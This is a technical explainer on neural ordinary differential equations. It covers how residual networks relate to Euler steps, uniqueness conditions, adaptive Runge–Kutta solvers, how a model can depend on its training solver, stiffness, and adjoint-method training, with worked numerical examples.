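# Neural ordinary differential equations: how they compute, and why they are hard to constrain and verify

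## From residual layers to a differential equation

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation. An ordinary differential equation relates a quantity to its own rate of change. For example, the speed at which a cup of coffee cools depends on how hot it still is. Scientists have written such equations by hand for centuries, but in a neural ODE, a neural network trained on data replaces the handwritten formula. A numerical program called a solver then follows the equation from the input to compute the output. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) gave the model its name and present form in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*.

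People use neural ODEs in two ways. Some replace a stack of layers with one, for instance in an image classifier, where "time" only represents depth in the network. Others fit one to a process that unfolds in time, such as the course of a disease. *On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2021), a doctoral thesis that also surveys the field, shows how close this second use is to ordinary modelling. Its example is the SIR model of epidemics, which tracks the susceptible, infected and removed shares of a population and has two constants, one for infection and one for removal. A modeller can fit those constants to observed data by gradient descent. If the modeller replaces the right-hand side of the equations with a neural network and fits its weights the same way, the result is a neural ODE.

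Kidger also distinguishes neural ODEs from physics-informed neural networks, which are often confused with them. In a neural ODE the network specifies the differential equation, while a physics-informed neural network represents the solution of an equation specified in advance.

### A residual layer is one Euler step

An ordinary neural network passes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, through a fixed number of layers. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer computes a correction and adds it to the hidden state:

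x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k), θ(k))

Here k counts the layers, f is a small network and θ(k) stands for the weights of layer k.

Now take a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, t), and try to follow its solution on a computer. Over a short stretch of time h, the rate of change is roughly (x(t+h) − x(t)) / h. Setting that equal to f and rearranging gives

x(t+h) ≈ x(t) + h · f(x(t), t)

Euler's method, the simplest solver, computes the rate of change at the current state, adds h times that rate to the state, and repeats. With h = 1, each step is the same update as a residual layer.

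The argument also runs the other way. Fix a total depth T, divide it among N layers so that each takes a step of h = T/N, and let N grow. Each layer then moves the hidden state by less and less, and in the limit the stack of layers becomes

dx/dt = f(x(t), t, θ), with x(0) = the input

The output is the final hidden state, x(T) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵀ f(x(t), t, θ) dt. The same weights θ now apply at every depth, but the model's behavior can still vary with depth because f takes t as an input.

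In Kidger's example of a complete classifier, the input x(0) is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, represented as a block of 3,072 numbers. The function f is a convolutional network, and its output must have the same shape as x because it is the rate of change of x. The solver computes x(T) from x(0). A final ordinary layer then turns x(T) into ten scores, one for each class, and a standard function rescales them into probabilities.

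The function f is a *vector field*, which assigns to every point and time an arrow giving the direction and speed of motion there. The path x(t) that starts at one input and follows the arrows is a *trajectory*. The equation together with its starting value is an *initial value problem*. The *exact flow* is the map from x(0) to x(T) that the true solution defines. For a neural vector field, this map almost never has a formula, so a solver approximates it, usually one that adapts its step length.

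In the model described so far, the starting value determines every later value. Many real processes also respond to outside influences while they run, such as the dose of a drug or the position of a valve. A *control input* u(t) represents such an influence as another argument of f, giving dx/dt = f(x, u(t), t, θ).

### A worked example

If a quantity decays according to dx/dt = −x from x(0) = 1, the exact value of x(1) is 1/e, about 0.368. Approximating x(1) by Euler's method with four steps of size h = 0.25 is the same computation as running a residual network with four identical layers. Each layer multiplies the hidden state by 0.75, so the state goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.5625, 0.422 and finally 0.316.

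For T = 1, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) prove in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that the error of Euler's method is at most C(e^L − 1) / (2NL), where L limits how fast the vector field changes from point to point and C measures how sharply the trajectory bends. In this example both equal 1, so the error is at most about 0.859/N.

| Steps N | Euler's answer | Error against 0.368 | Bound on the error |
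|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.019 | 0.086 |

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The bound always holds, but from two steps on it is several times larger than the error, as is common with guarantees of this type.

### When the equation has exactly one solution

None of this would mean much if the equation had no solution, or had several. The condition that rules this out concerns the *Lipschitz constant*, a bound on how fast a function's output can change per unit change of its input. A vector field has Lipschitz constant L in x if, for any two points x and y and every time t,

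‖f(x, t) − f(y, t)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

By Picard's existence theorem, in the form Kidger gives, if f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in x, with one constant L that holds for all t in [0, T], then every starting value x(0) has exactly one differentiable trajectory on the whole of [0, T].

Without the Lipschitz condition, a solution can fail to exist up to time T, or there can be more than one. The equation dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, so there is no output at T = 1 or later. The equation dx/dt = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0 has more than one solution, since x can stay at 0 forever or follow t². Neither equation meets the condition, because the slope of x² grows without limit as x grows and the slope of the square root is infinite at zero.

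Chen and colleagues point out that a network with finite weights and the usual activation functions, such as tanh or ReLU, meets the condition. Most neural ODEs therefore meet it by construction, but a network that multiplies hidden units by one another may not, since x² is such a product. The theorem also does not limit the size of L. A trained network can satisfy it with a Lipschitz constant so large that the factor e^L makes the error bound above useless.

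Uniqueness also limits the functions a plain neural ODE can represent, because two trajectories with different starting points can never reach the same point at the same time.

### How close real residual networks come to the limit

Sander and colleagues show that a deep ResNet is not necessarily a crude numerical solution of a neural ODE, because each layer has its own weights, and these need not vary smoothly with depth. This is true even though their networks include the 1/N factor, which makes the steps shrink.

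In one of their counterexamples, the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and f ignores x and returns the square of its weight. Each of the N layers then adds 1/N, so a network that starts at zero ends at 1. In the natural continuous version, the weight moves linearly back and forth between +1 and −1. Its square averages one third, so the differential equation ends at 1/3, and adding layers to the network does not close the gap.

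They also have a positive result for networks with linear layers. If neighbouring layers start with nearly equal weights and the initial loss is small enough, an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent keeps those weights close, and the network approaches a neural ODE at a rate of 1/N. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) limit the correspondence during training to networks whose layers all share the same weight matrix. That seems too strict given the linear case, though the two results concern different versions of gradient descent.

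Trained ResNets are often poorly described as discretised ODEs, even though the description fits the formula for a residual layer well. Sander and colleagues tried to train a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large image collection, with a method that treats the layers as steps of an ODE and recovers earlier hidden states by stepping backwards, but the training failed.

### Where the idea came from

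Continuous-time networks are much older than the name "neural ordinary differential equation". *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) begins its account of them in machine learning with John Hopfield, who in the 1980s described networks as electrical circuits of amplifiers, resistors and capacitors. These networks could solve optimisation problems by settling into low points of an energy landscape, but they could do nothing except settle. Funahashi and Nakamura later proved that continuous-time recurrent networks can approximate the trajectories of any smooth dynamical system over a finite time to any desired accuracy.

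The training method also has earlier origins. It uses the adjoint method, which obtains gradients by solving a second equation backwards in time. Chen and colleagues trace this use to papers by LeCun and co-authors in 1988 and Pearlmutter in 1995, but add that nobody had demonstrated it practically. In his history, Kidger gives more credit to the 1990s, citing work from 1992 that trained a neural vector field to match the dynamics of a chemical reaction and work from 1994 that combined a neural ODE with known mechanistic terms.

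In 2017 and 2018 several groups, among them Haber and Ruthotto, and Lu and co-authors, interpreted residual networks as discretised differential equations. Chen and colleagues then replaced the layers with a differential equation, solved it with a general-purpose solver and showed how to train the model through the solver. Their paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and according to Kidger it established the topic as a field.

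The best-known experiment in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It replaced the six residual blocks of a small ResNet with one neural ODE. The ResNet had 0.60 million parameters and a test error of 0.41%, while the neural ODE had 0.22 million parameters and a test error of 0.42%. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the difference in error amounts to one image. The conference version of the paper presented this as a saving in parameters and gave "parameter efficiency" its own paragraph among the model's advantages.

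The current version keeps the numbers but omits the paragraph that made that claim, and thanks a reader, Yuval Frommer, for "pointing out an unsupported claim about parameter efficiency". AIM's *Noted ML Researcher Exposes His Own Paper At NeurIPS, Sets Healthy Precedent* (2019) reported that David Duvenaud, one of the four authors, said in a talk at NeurIPS 2019 that the baselines had not been tuned. Nobody had checked whether a smaller ResNet, or one that reused the same weights in all six blocks, would have done equally well with 0.22 million parameters. The comparison shows that a neural ODE can match a small ResNet on an easy task.

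This match did not hold on harder image tasks. Sander and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the neural ODEs tried on ImageNet had reached only the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet, and Kidger advises against using them for image classification.

### Where neural ODEs are used now

Most current work is on time series and scientific modelling, especially where measurements arrive at uneven intervals. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* highlight irregular time series and the recovery of physical laws from data. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) cites applications to chemical kinetics, turbulence, water systems and climate models. Other applications appear in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) and *Integrating Mechanistic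 and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026). Benchmark results are mixed. Oh, Kam and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Differential Equations for Time Series Analysis*, report that in forecasting the motion of a simulated hopping robot, a latent ODE (a neural ODE that runs on an encoded summary of the data) had a mean squared error of 0.029, against 0.223 for a recurrent network given the time gaps. The recurrent network did better at predicting sepsis in 40,335 patients. Without information on how often staff took measurements, it scored 0.840 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the latent ODE scored 0.495. The best score, 0.884, came from an extension with random noise in the equation, which members of the same team had developed.

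### Three tasks and three objects

Scientific and medical uses require more than a good average score. One requirement is *constraining* the model, for example so that a concentration never goes negative or a vehicle never leaves its lane. Another is *verifying* it, which means proving that a property holds for every input in a set, for example that no small change to a picture alters its label. The third is working out what the output would have been for *counterfactual inputs*, which the model was not given, such as a different starting value or a different dose at hour three.

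The continuous structure makes neural ODEs harder to constrain and verify than ordinary networks. An ordinary network is a finite list of operations that a proof can go through one by one, but a neural ODE's output is the solution to a differential equation, and that solution has no usable formula. A constraint on the trajectory has to hold at every instant, including those between the solver's steps. When the model predicts how a patient would respond to a different dose, the prediction also depends on how well it represents the patient, which it may have got wrong.

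So it matters whether a statement is about the exact flow that the equation defines, the *computed model* (the map that the solver produces), or the *real system* that the equation may be meant to describe.

The decay example shows how the exact flow, the computed model and the real system can differ. Suppose dx/dt = −x describes a drug clearing from the blood, and the level must be above 0.35 at time 1. The exact flow gives 0.368, which passes, but the computed model, with ten Euler steps, gives 0.349, which fails. If the patient clears the drug ten per cent faster than the equation predicts, the real level is 0.333, which also fails. A proof about the exact flow applies to the computed model only with a bound on the solver's error, and a proof about either one applies to the patient only with evidence that the equation is right.

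## How a numerical solver computes the output

Euler's method with equal steps does not estimate its error. Most neural ODEs therefore use an *adaptive* solver, which estimates the error at every step and uses the estimate to set the length of the next step.

### One step of an adaptive solver

The usual adaptive solvers are Runge–Kutta methods, which Carl Runge and Wilhelm Kutta developed around 1900. For greater accuracy, a Runge–Kutta method evaluates the vector field at several points within each step, rather than once as Euler's method does, and moves the state by a weighted average of the results. A method has *order* r if its total error shrinks in proportion to h^r, where h is the step length. Halving the step halves the error of Euler's method, which has order 1, but divides the error of the classic four-evaluation method, RK4, by about 16.

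An adaptive solver takes one step as follows:

1. It evaluates the vector field at a few points within a trial step of length h.
2. It combines these evaluations in two ways, which gives two estimates of the next state, one of higher order than the other. The second estimate costs almost nothing because it reuses the same evaluations.
3. It takes the difference between the two estimates as a measure of the error and divides it by the tolerance. The result is a number δ.
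4. If δ is at most 1, the solver accepts the step and moves to the new state. If δ is larger, it rejects the step and tries again from the same place.
5. In both cases it sets the next trial length by the rule h ← h · δ^(−1/p), where p is the power of h with which the difference shrinks.

With p = 4, halving the step divides the difference by 16. So if the difference is 16 times the tolerance, the rule gives 16^(−1/4) = 1/2, and the next trial step is half as long. If the difference is a sixteenth of the tolerance, the step doubles. Real solvers also multiply the step by a safety factor slightly below 1, so that the next difference is not right at the tolerance. The tolerance is usually a fixed amount plus a fraction of the size of the current state (Pal, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Opening the Blackbox*).

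Suppose a solver solves the decay equation dx/dt = −x from x = 1, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a trial step of 0.5. The lower-order estimate is Euler's, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The higher-order estimate uses the average of the rates at the start and end of the Euler step, −1 and −0.5, and gives 1 − 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.625. The estimates differ by 0.125, so δ = 0.125/0.01 = 12.5 and the solver rejects the step. For this pair p = 2, so the rule gives a new step of 0.5 · 12.5^(−1/2), about 0.141, which a safety factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.127. The estimates now differ by 0.0081, so the solver accepts the step. The new state is 0.8808, and the exact value is 0.8805.

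The tolerance therefore limits the estimated error of each step, not the error of the final output. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, write the final error as a sum of the step errors, each carried forward to time T by the flow. If the flow pulls neighbouring trajectories apart, a small early error can become large. The estimated step error can also be far too low where the vector field is not smooth, because both formulas used to compute it assume smoothness and can be wrong in the same way.

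### Depth becomes a count of function evaluations

The solver's step sizes depend on the input because the error in each step depends on the current state. In the decay example, the two estimates differ by h²x/2, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the longest acceptable step is 0.141 from x = 1 but only 0.014 from x = 100. With a neural vector field, an input whose trajectory bends sharply needs many short steps, while another may need only a few. A neural ODE therefore has no fixed number of steps, whereas a 50-layer ResNet applies 50 layers to every image.

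Chen and colleagues use the number of *function evaluations*, the times the solver calls the vector field, as the closest equivalent of a layer count. Rejected steps add to this number. In their experiments, the running time of a forward pass was proportional to it, so a looser tolerance makes the pass faster but less accurate. A user can train with a tight tolerance and then loosen it for faster predictions. They used tolerances from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for sequences to 10⁻³ for classification.

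The number of function evaluations also rose during training. Chen and colleagues write that this is "presumably" due to the model's growing complexity. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the solver works. A network with small initial weights gives a weak, smooth vector field with almost straight trajectories. Training has to bend them to separate the classes, which widens the gap between the solver's two estimates and shortens its steps. A neural ODE can therefore become slower to train and run as training continues. Choosing a number of layers would limit the computation in advance, but a neural ODE has no such limit.

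To process several inputs at once, Chen and colleagues combine the inputs' states into a single large equation, and the solver chooses one sequence of steps for the whole batch. The computed output for one input can therefore depend slightly on the others in its batch. Variable steps also make it harder to prove anything about the computation, so some verification methods restrict the steps that a solver may choose.

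### The solver is part of the model

Euler's method for dx/dt = −x over time T = 2 gives very different outputs depending on the number of steps. With one step, the output is x + 2 · (−x) = −x.

| Euler steps | Computed output |
|---|---|
| 1 | −x |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063x |
| 10 | 0.107x |
| 100 | 0.133x |
| Exact flow | 0.135x |

No exact flow in one dimension can turn every x into −x, because the trajectories would have to cross. A computed model can, because a single long step can jump over the crossing point.

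Suppose a final layer has learned to classify inputs by the sign of the output, with a negative output meaning a positive input. With one Euler step, this classifier is always right. With two steps, every output is zero, so the classifier cannot tell positive inputs from negative ones. With four or more steps, it is always wrong. Solving the same equation more accurately breaks the model because the final layer had adapted to the solver's error.

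Trained networks fail in this way too. In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with one solver and tested them with others. One task was to classify points on three concentric rings, with the inner and outer rings in the same class. A model trained with two steps of length 1/2 was very accurate, but its computed trajectories crossed, and the classifier used the crossings to tell the classes apart. With steps of 1/4, the crossings disappeared and accuracy dropped sharply. A model trained with short steps kept its accuracy when tested with even shorter ones.

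They repeated the experiment on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained with Euler's method and RK4 at many step lengths, and with two adaptive solvers at many tolerances. They then tested each model with steps from half to twice the original length, or with tolerances from a tenth to ten times the original. Accuracy with the training solver did not clearly depend on the step length. Accuracy with a finer solver fell whenever the training steps had been longer than some critical length, which differed from task to task. So a good test score with the training solver cannot show whether the model has learned an equation or a discrete network that happens to look like one. Higher-order solvers can take longer steps before this problem appears, and adaptive solvers also have it if the tolerance is too loose.

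A classifier can also use solver error when trajectories do not cross. In another example, four points spiral outward at increasing speed, and Euler's method with steps of about 0.003 leaves them where a straight line can separate the two classes. With steps of about 0.0003, no such line exists. The solver's small errors are in similar directions, so they add up to a feature that the classifier can use.

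Ott and colleagues propose a test in which a model does not correspond to an ODE if its performance depends on the exact solver settings. Their training algorithm applies this test every 50 iterations by running one batch with the training solver and again with a much more accurate one. If the model's accuracy differs by more than 0.1 between the two runs, the algorithm halves the training solver's step size. Otherwise, it lengthens the step by ten per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), Ott, Hennig and colleagues also ran the algorithm on MNIST and on a simulated particle that slides with friction into one of three valleys.

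| Task | Evaluations at the critical step, from a grid search | Accuracy, grid search | Average evaluations, algorithm | Accuracy, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 65–129 | 98.7% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| Three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |

The low accuracy on CIFAR10 comes from a deliberately simple architecture. The algorithm avoids a search over step lengths, but passing its test is weak evidence about any single input because the test compares accuracy on one batch and accepts a gap of up to ten percentage points. Ott and colleagues also construct a vector field whose Euler trajectories do not cross at a step length of 1, cross at 1/2, and no longer cross at 1/32, so good behavior at one step length does not guarantee good behavior at a shorter one.

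A model can also be a proper ODE but the wrong one. The valleys task comes from a known equation whose vector field draws the particle to a resting point in each valley. The learned field had no such resting points and only pushed the classes towards different regions.

### Why a fit to data can give the wrong equation

In scientific uses, the accuracy of the vector field itself matters because it is supposed to be the law behind the data. Suppose measurements arrive once per unit of time from a system that obeys dx/dt = −x, so each value is 0.368 times the one before. A model that takes one Euler step between measurements fits this perfectly if it learns dx/dt = −0.632x, because 1 − 0.632 = 0.368. It has learned the average rate over the interval, not the instantaneous rate, so its decay constant is 0.632 when the true value is 1. Halving the step without retraining moves the prediction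 from 0.368 to 0.468, away from the true value. A model that takes one RK4 step instead learns a constant of about 1.022, which is two per cent off.

In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues trained small networks to predict each measurement of a simulated pendulum from the previous one, using a single step of Euler's method, the midpoint method (order 2) or RK4. All the models fitted the data closely. When the researchers halved the step, the Euler model drifted far from the true motion, while the other two stayed accurate. The vector fields learned with the midpoint method and RK4 also worked when the researchers swapped the two solvers. The field learned with Euler's method gave errors orders of magnitude larger with either of those solvers.

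*Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) applies a similar test to a frictionless oscillator, using a linear model that could in principle represent the true equation exactly. The model trained with Euler's method still failed at steps ten times finer than the training data, while the one trained with RK4 passed. The Euler-trained model failed because, at the training interval of 0.1, even a perfect fit gives an equation whose exact solution loses about five per cent of its amplitude per unit of time, whereas the real oscillator's amplitude stays constant.

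A neural ODE can avoid depending heavily on the solver used to train it. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with an adaptive solver and then tested it with five others. Its error was 4.85% with the training solver and between 4.92% and 5.52% with the rest. On CIFAR100, a harder set with 100 classes, the error rose from 22.66% to at most 24.44%. These are averages over a test set, so the predicted labels of some pictures may have changed, but the increases are far smaller than the collapse in accuracy that Ott and colleagues saw with coarse steps.

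### Stiff equations and how to avoid them

Some equations, called *stiff*, force a solver to take tiny steps even where the solution hardly changes. For example, suppose x decays slowly, with dx/dt = −x, and y decays very fast, with dy/dt = −1000y. After 0.01 units of time y has almost vanished, and steps of 0.1 would follow x well enough. But in Euler's method a step of 0.1 multiplies y by 1 − 100 = −99, so a remaining value of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 1 in magnitude in five steps. To keep y from growing, Euler's method needs steps shorter than 0.002, which means more than 500 evaluations per unit of time.

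Euler's method and the usual Runge–Kutta methods are *explicit*: they compute the new state directly from rates already computed. *Implicit* methods use the rate at the end of the step, which is not yet known, so they must solve an equation to find it. They remain stable on stiff problems, but each step takes more computation. Pal and colleagues note that stiffness has no precise definition, and quote a working definition of stiff equations as problems for which "explicit methods don't work". Chen and colleagues used an implicit method for their image classifier.

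Many different vector fields carry the same inputs to the same outputs, so a penalty added to the loss can also steer training towards one that is easy to solve. Earlier methods penalised high-order derivatives of the trajectory, which take a lot of computation. Pal and colleagues instead penalise quantities that the solver already has. One penalty adds up the error estimates of all steps, each multiplied by its step length. The other adds up estimates of stiffness, which the solver gets by evaluating the vector field at two nearby states and dividing the difference in rates by the difference in states.

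On MNIST, with a tolerance of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, the error penalty cut the number of evaluations from 253 to 177. Prediction time fell from 0.094 to 0.060 seconds and training time from 0.98 to 0.82 hours, while test accuracy fell from 97.94% to 97.32%. The stiffness penalty alone did not help, with 259 evaluations. The older derivative penalty cut evaluations to 80 with 97.89% accuracy, but training took 1.19 hours. The error penalty rewards a small error estimate, which is only the difference between two formulas' results. Training could in principle find a vector field on which both formulas agree and are wrong, so checking with a different solver remains worthwhile.

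### When a deep residual network is close to an ODE

Conversely, one can ask whether an ordinary residual network is close to some differential equation after training. Sander and colleagues showed, using alternating weights, that adding layers is not enough to ensure this. Existing results that ensure closeness require the weights to vary smoothly with depth or to be identical in all layers.

The loss function can encourage weights to change smoothly from layer to layer. Thorpe and van Gennip added a penalty on the difference between the weights of neighbouring layers, as Avelin and Nyström (2019) describe in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*. As the number of layers grows, the best weights for the network converge to the best weights for the corresponding ODE. This result applies only to the best weights, which training may not find.

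Avelin and Nyström study the training of networks in which every layer has the same weights. They model stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, as a continuous random process, and compare the results for a network with N layers and for the neural ODE. Throughout training, the expected weights and expected loss of the two differ by at most a constant divided by N. The proof requires a penalty on large weights and a cap on the weights that enter the network. Because the constant depends on the number of weights and the length of training, the theorem gives the rate at which the gap shrinks but can't be used to choose the number of layers. In their experiments, the gap often shrank faster than the theorem guarantees.

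Large networks rarely share weights across layers, and the transformers behind today's language models have different weights in each layer. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, treat each such layer, including its attention and feed-forward parts, as one step of length T/M, where M is the number of layers. They treat the weights as a function of depth. If the area between this function and some fixed function shrinks to zero as M grows, the transformer's hidden states converge to the trajectory of an ODE. Weights that alternate between +1 and −1 don't meet this condition, because the area between them and any fixed function does not shrink below T as M grows.

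The theorem also requires bounded weights and a slightly modified layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the hidden state, so that it never divides by zero. The step length T/M is also an idealisation, because a standard transformer adds each layer's full output however many layers it has. The theorem assumes that the weights converge in this way and does not show that training produces such weights.

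## How the model is trained

Training a neural ODE means adjusting the weights θ to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far the output x(T) is from the desired one. Gradient descent requires the derivative of L with respect to every weight. In an ordinary network, backpropagation finds these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first. It uses the hidden states of all the layers, so the computer has to store them during the forward pass. If a neural ODE's solver takes 200 steps with six evaluations of the vector field each, backpropagation through the solver requires storing the internal values of all 1,200 evaluations. The adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues used in 2018, avoids this storage.

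### The adjoint method, step by step

The *adjoint* is a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t), the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at time t. It gives the change in the loss if something nudged the hidden state at time t and the equation then ran on as usual. Chen and colleagues derive its equation as follows:

1. At the final time, the loss gives the adjoint directly, as a(T) = ∂L/∂x(T).
2. Over a short time ε, the state moves to x(t+ε) ≈ x(t) + ε · f(x(t), t, θ). A small nudge δ at time t therefore becomes (I + ε ∂f/∂x) δ at time t+ε. Here I is the identity matrix and ∂f/∂x is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each output of f with respect to each component of x.
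3. By the chain rule, a(t)ᵀ = a(t+ε)ᵀ (I + ε ∂f/∂x).
4. Subtracting a(t+ε)ᵀ from both sides, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂x.

This is backpropagation through infinitely thin layers. The weights need one more step, because they affect the rate of change at every moment. During a short time ε, a small change δθ in the weights shifts the state by ε (∂f/∂θ) δθ, and the adjoint converts that shift into a change in the loss. Adding up the contributions from all times gives

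dL/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ a(t)ᵀ ∂f/∂θ dt

For example, let dx/dt = −θx with θ = 1 and x(0) = 1, and let the loss be x(1). The adjoint starts from a(1) = 1 and satisfies da/dt = a, so a(t) = e^(t−1). Since ∂f/∂θ = −x = −e^(−t), the integrand a ∂f/∂θ is −e^(−1) at every time from 0 to 1, and the gradient is about −0.368. Differentiating the known solution x(1) = e^(−θ) gives the same value.

Both the adjoint equation and the integral use x(t) along the whole trajectory. Instead of storing it, Chen and colleagues compute it again by running the equation backwards from x(T). One call to the solver carries three things from time T to time 0: the state, the adjoint, and a running total g for the gradient. They start at x(T), ∂L/∂x(T) and 0, and follow

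dx/dt = f, da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂x, dg/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂θ

At time 0, g equals dL/dθ. The solver needs only the products aᵀ ∂f/∂x and aᵀ ∂f/∂θ, which automatic differentiation computes in about the time of one evaluation of f. It never computes the full Jacobian ∂f/∂x, which would have 9.4 million entries for an image of 3,072 numbers.

Memory use does not grow with depth because the solver keeps only the current values of x, a and g, however many steps it takes. If the loss also depends on the state at intermediate times, as with a series of measurements, the backward solve stops at each of those times and adds that measurement's gradient to the adjoint.

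### The cost of the backward solve

*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) compares the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through the solver's steps on the task of learning which of 100 simulated particles are joined by springs. The adjoint method used 1,879 MiB (roughly megabytes) of graphics memory, compared with 15,954 for direct backpropagation, but it took 5.4 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3.5. In another configuration, direct backpropagation ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte card.

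Early versions of *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* suggested that the adjoint method also saved computation, reporting that the backward pass needed about half as many function evaluations as the forward pass. In 2026 Leonardo Vanni and co-authors, who were replicating a related paper, traced this result to a bug in the experiment's logging. Chen and colleagues have corrected the figure, and the median ratio of backward to forward evaluations is now about 0.8 for tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. They still suggest that the method may need slightly less computation than direct backpropagation in this setting.

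By a rough count, the adjoint method's backward pass takes less work than direct backpropagation's only if it uses fewer than about half as many evaluations as the forward pass. Each backward evaluation in the adjoint method computes f again as well as the products with the Jacobian, which is about twice the work of evaluating f once. Direct backpropagation has stored the results of f, so for each forward evaluation it computes only the products, which take about as much work as evaluating f once. With 0.8 times as many backward evaluations as forward ones, the adjoint method's backward pass takes about 1.6 times as much work. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) counts the work in the same way, as one recomputation of the trajectory plus one pass for the gradient.

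The spring experiment fits this count. With 168 evaluations in each direction, the adjoint method should take 1.5 times as long as direct backpropagation, and it took 1.54 times as long. The ratio of backward to forward evaluations varies a lot between problems. When the researchers kept only every hundredth measurement, the solver needed 74 evaluations forwards and 224 backwards.

Some of these backward evaluations are avoidable. The running total g has as many components as the network has weights, so it can dominate the solver's error test and cause many rejected steps. But neither x nor a depends on g, so an error in g does not spread to them. *Hey, that's not an ODE* (2020) shows that leaving such components out of the error test reduces rejected steps and speeds up training.

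### Why running backwards can fail

By the uniqueness theorem, the exact flow can always be reversed, but the computed one may not be. For example, the flow of dx/dt = −10x over T = 1 divides the difference between any two states by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and reversing it multiplies the difference by the same factor. An error of 0.000001 in x(1) therefore becomes an error of about 0.02 in the recovered x(0). An error of 0.001, the tolerance Chen and colleagues used for classification, would become about 22.

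Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, measured the error in recovering an input by solving the equation backwards. They used dx/dt = −max(0, 10x), which is the same as dx/dt = −10x for positive x, and ran it forwards from 1 and then backwards with MATLAB's standard adaptive solver. The recovered input was off by 1% with 11 steps and 0.4% with 18, and recovering it to single precision (about seven digits) took 211. For dx/dt = −100x, recovering the input to within 1% took about 200,000 steps. For dx/dt = −10,000x, it was impossible in double precision because the final state is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

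The same problem can arise in neural networks. Some convolutions act like the diffusion of heat, which quickly smooths out differences and is therefore hard to reverse. Gholami and colleagues passed a handwritten digit through a single randomly initialised convolutional block, and the backward solve returned an image that looked nothing like the original. On CIFAR10, a small network trained with the 2018 method did worse than the same network trained with accurate gradients, and training with the 2018 method and an adaptive solver diverged in the first epoch.

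Chen and colleagues had mentioned the problem, but wrote that it had not troubled them in practice and that they had checked the reversal informally. Both reports can be right, because the error depends on how strongly the learned vector field pulls trajectories together. But modellers often want a field that pulls them together, because it also shrinks the effect of small disturbances to the input.

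### Two different gradients

Even when the reversal works, the adjoint method approximates the gradient of the exact flow, while the training loss comes from the computed model. *GRADSOLVE* (Spurio Mancini, 2026) explains that the gradients of the exact flow and the computed model are not in general the same. The example above, dx/dt = −θx with θ = 1, shows the difference when the solver uses N Euler steps in each direction. The exact flow's gradient is −0.368.

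| Steps N | Input recovered by the backward solve (true value 1) | Gradient from the adjoint method | Derivative of the computed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.772 | −0.288 | −0.422 |
| 10 | 0.904 | −0.333 | −0.387 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −0.364 | −0.370 |

With four steps, the adjoint method's gradient is about a third smaller than the derivative of the number the model outputs. It is also inaccurate for the exact flow.

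Differentiating the solver's steps gives the values in the last column, apart from rounding. Researchers call this approach *discretise-then-optimise* and the adjoint method *optimise-then-discretise*. Discretise-then-optimise gives the right gradient of the computed loss, but it does not make the model a better differential equation. With a coarse solver, exact gradients can train the model to exploit the solver's errors, as happened with the concentric-rings classifier.

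With an adaptive solver, a tiny change in the weights can turn an accepted step into a rejected one. The output then jumps, so it has no derivative at that point. Spurio Mancini notes that Diffrax, a widely used library for solving differential equations, treats the accepted step sizes as constants and differentiates only the rest of the computation.

### Saving memory without running the equation backwards

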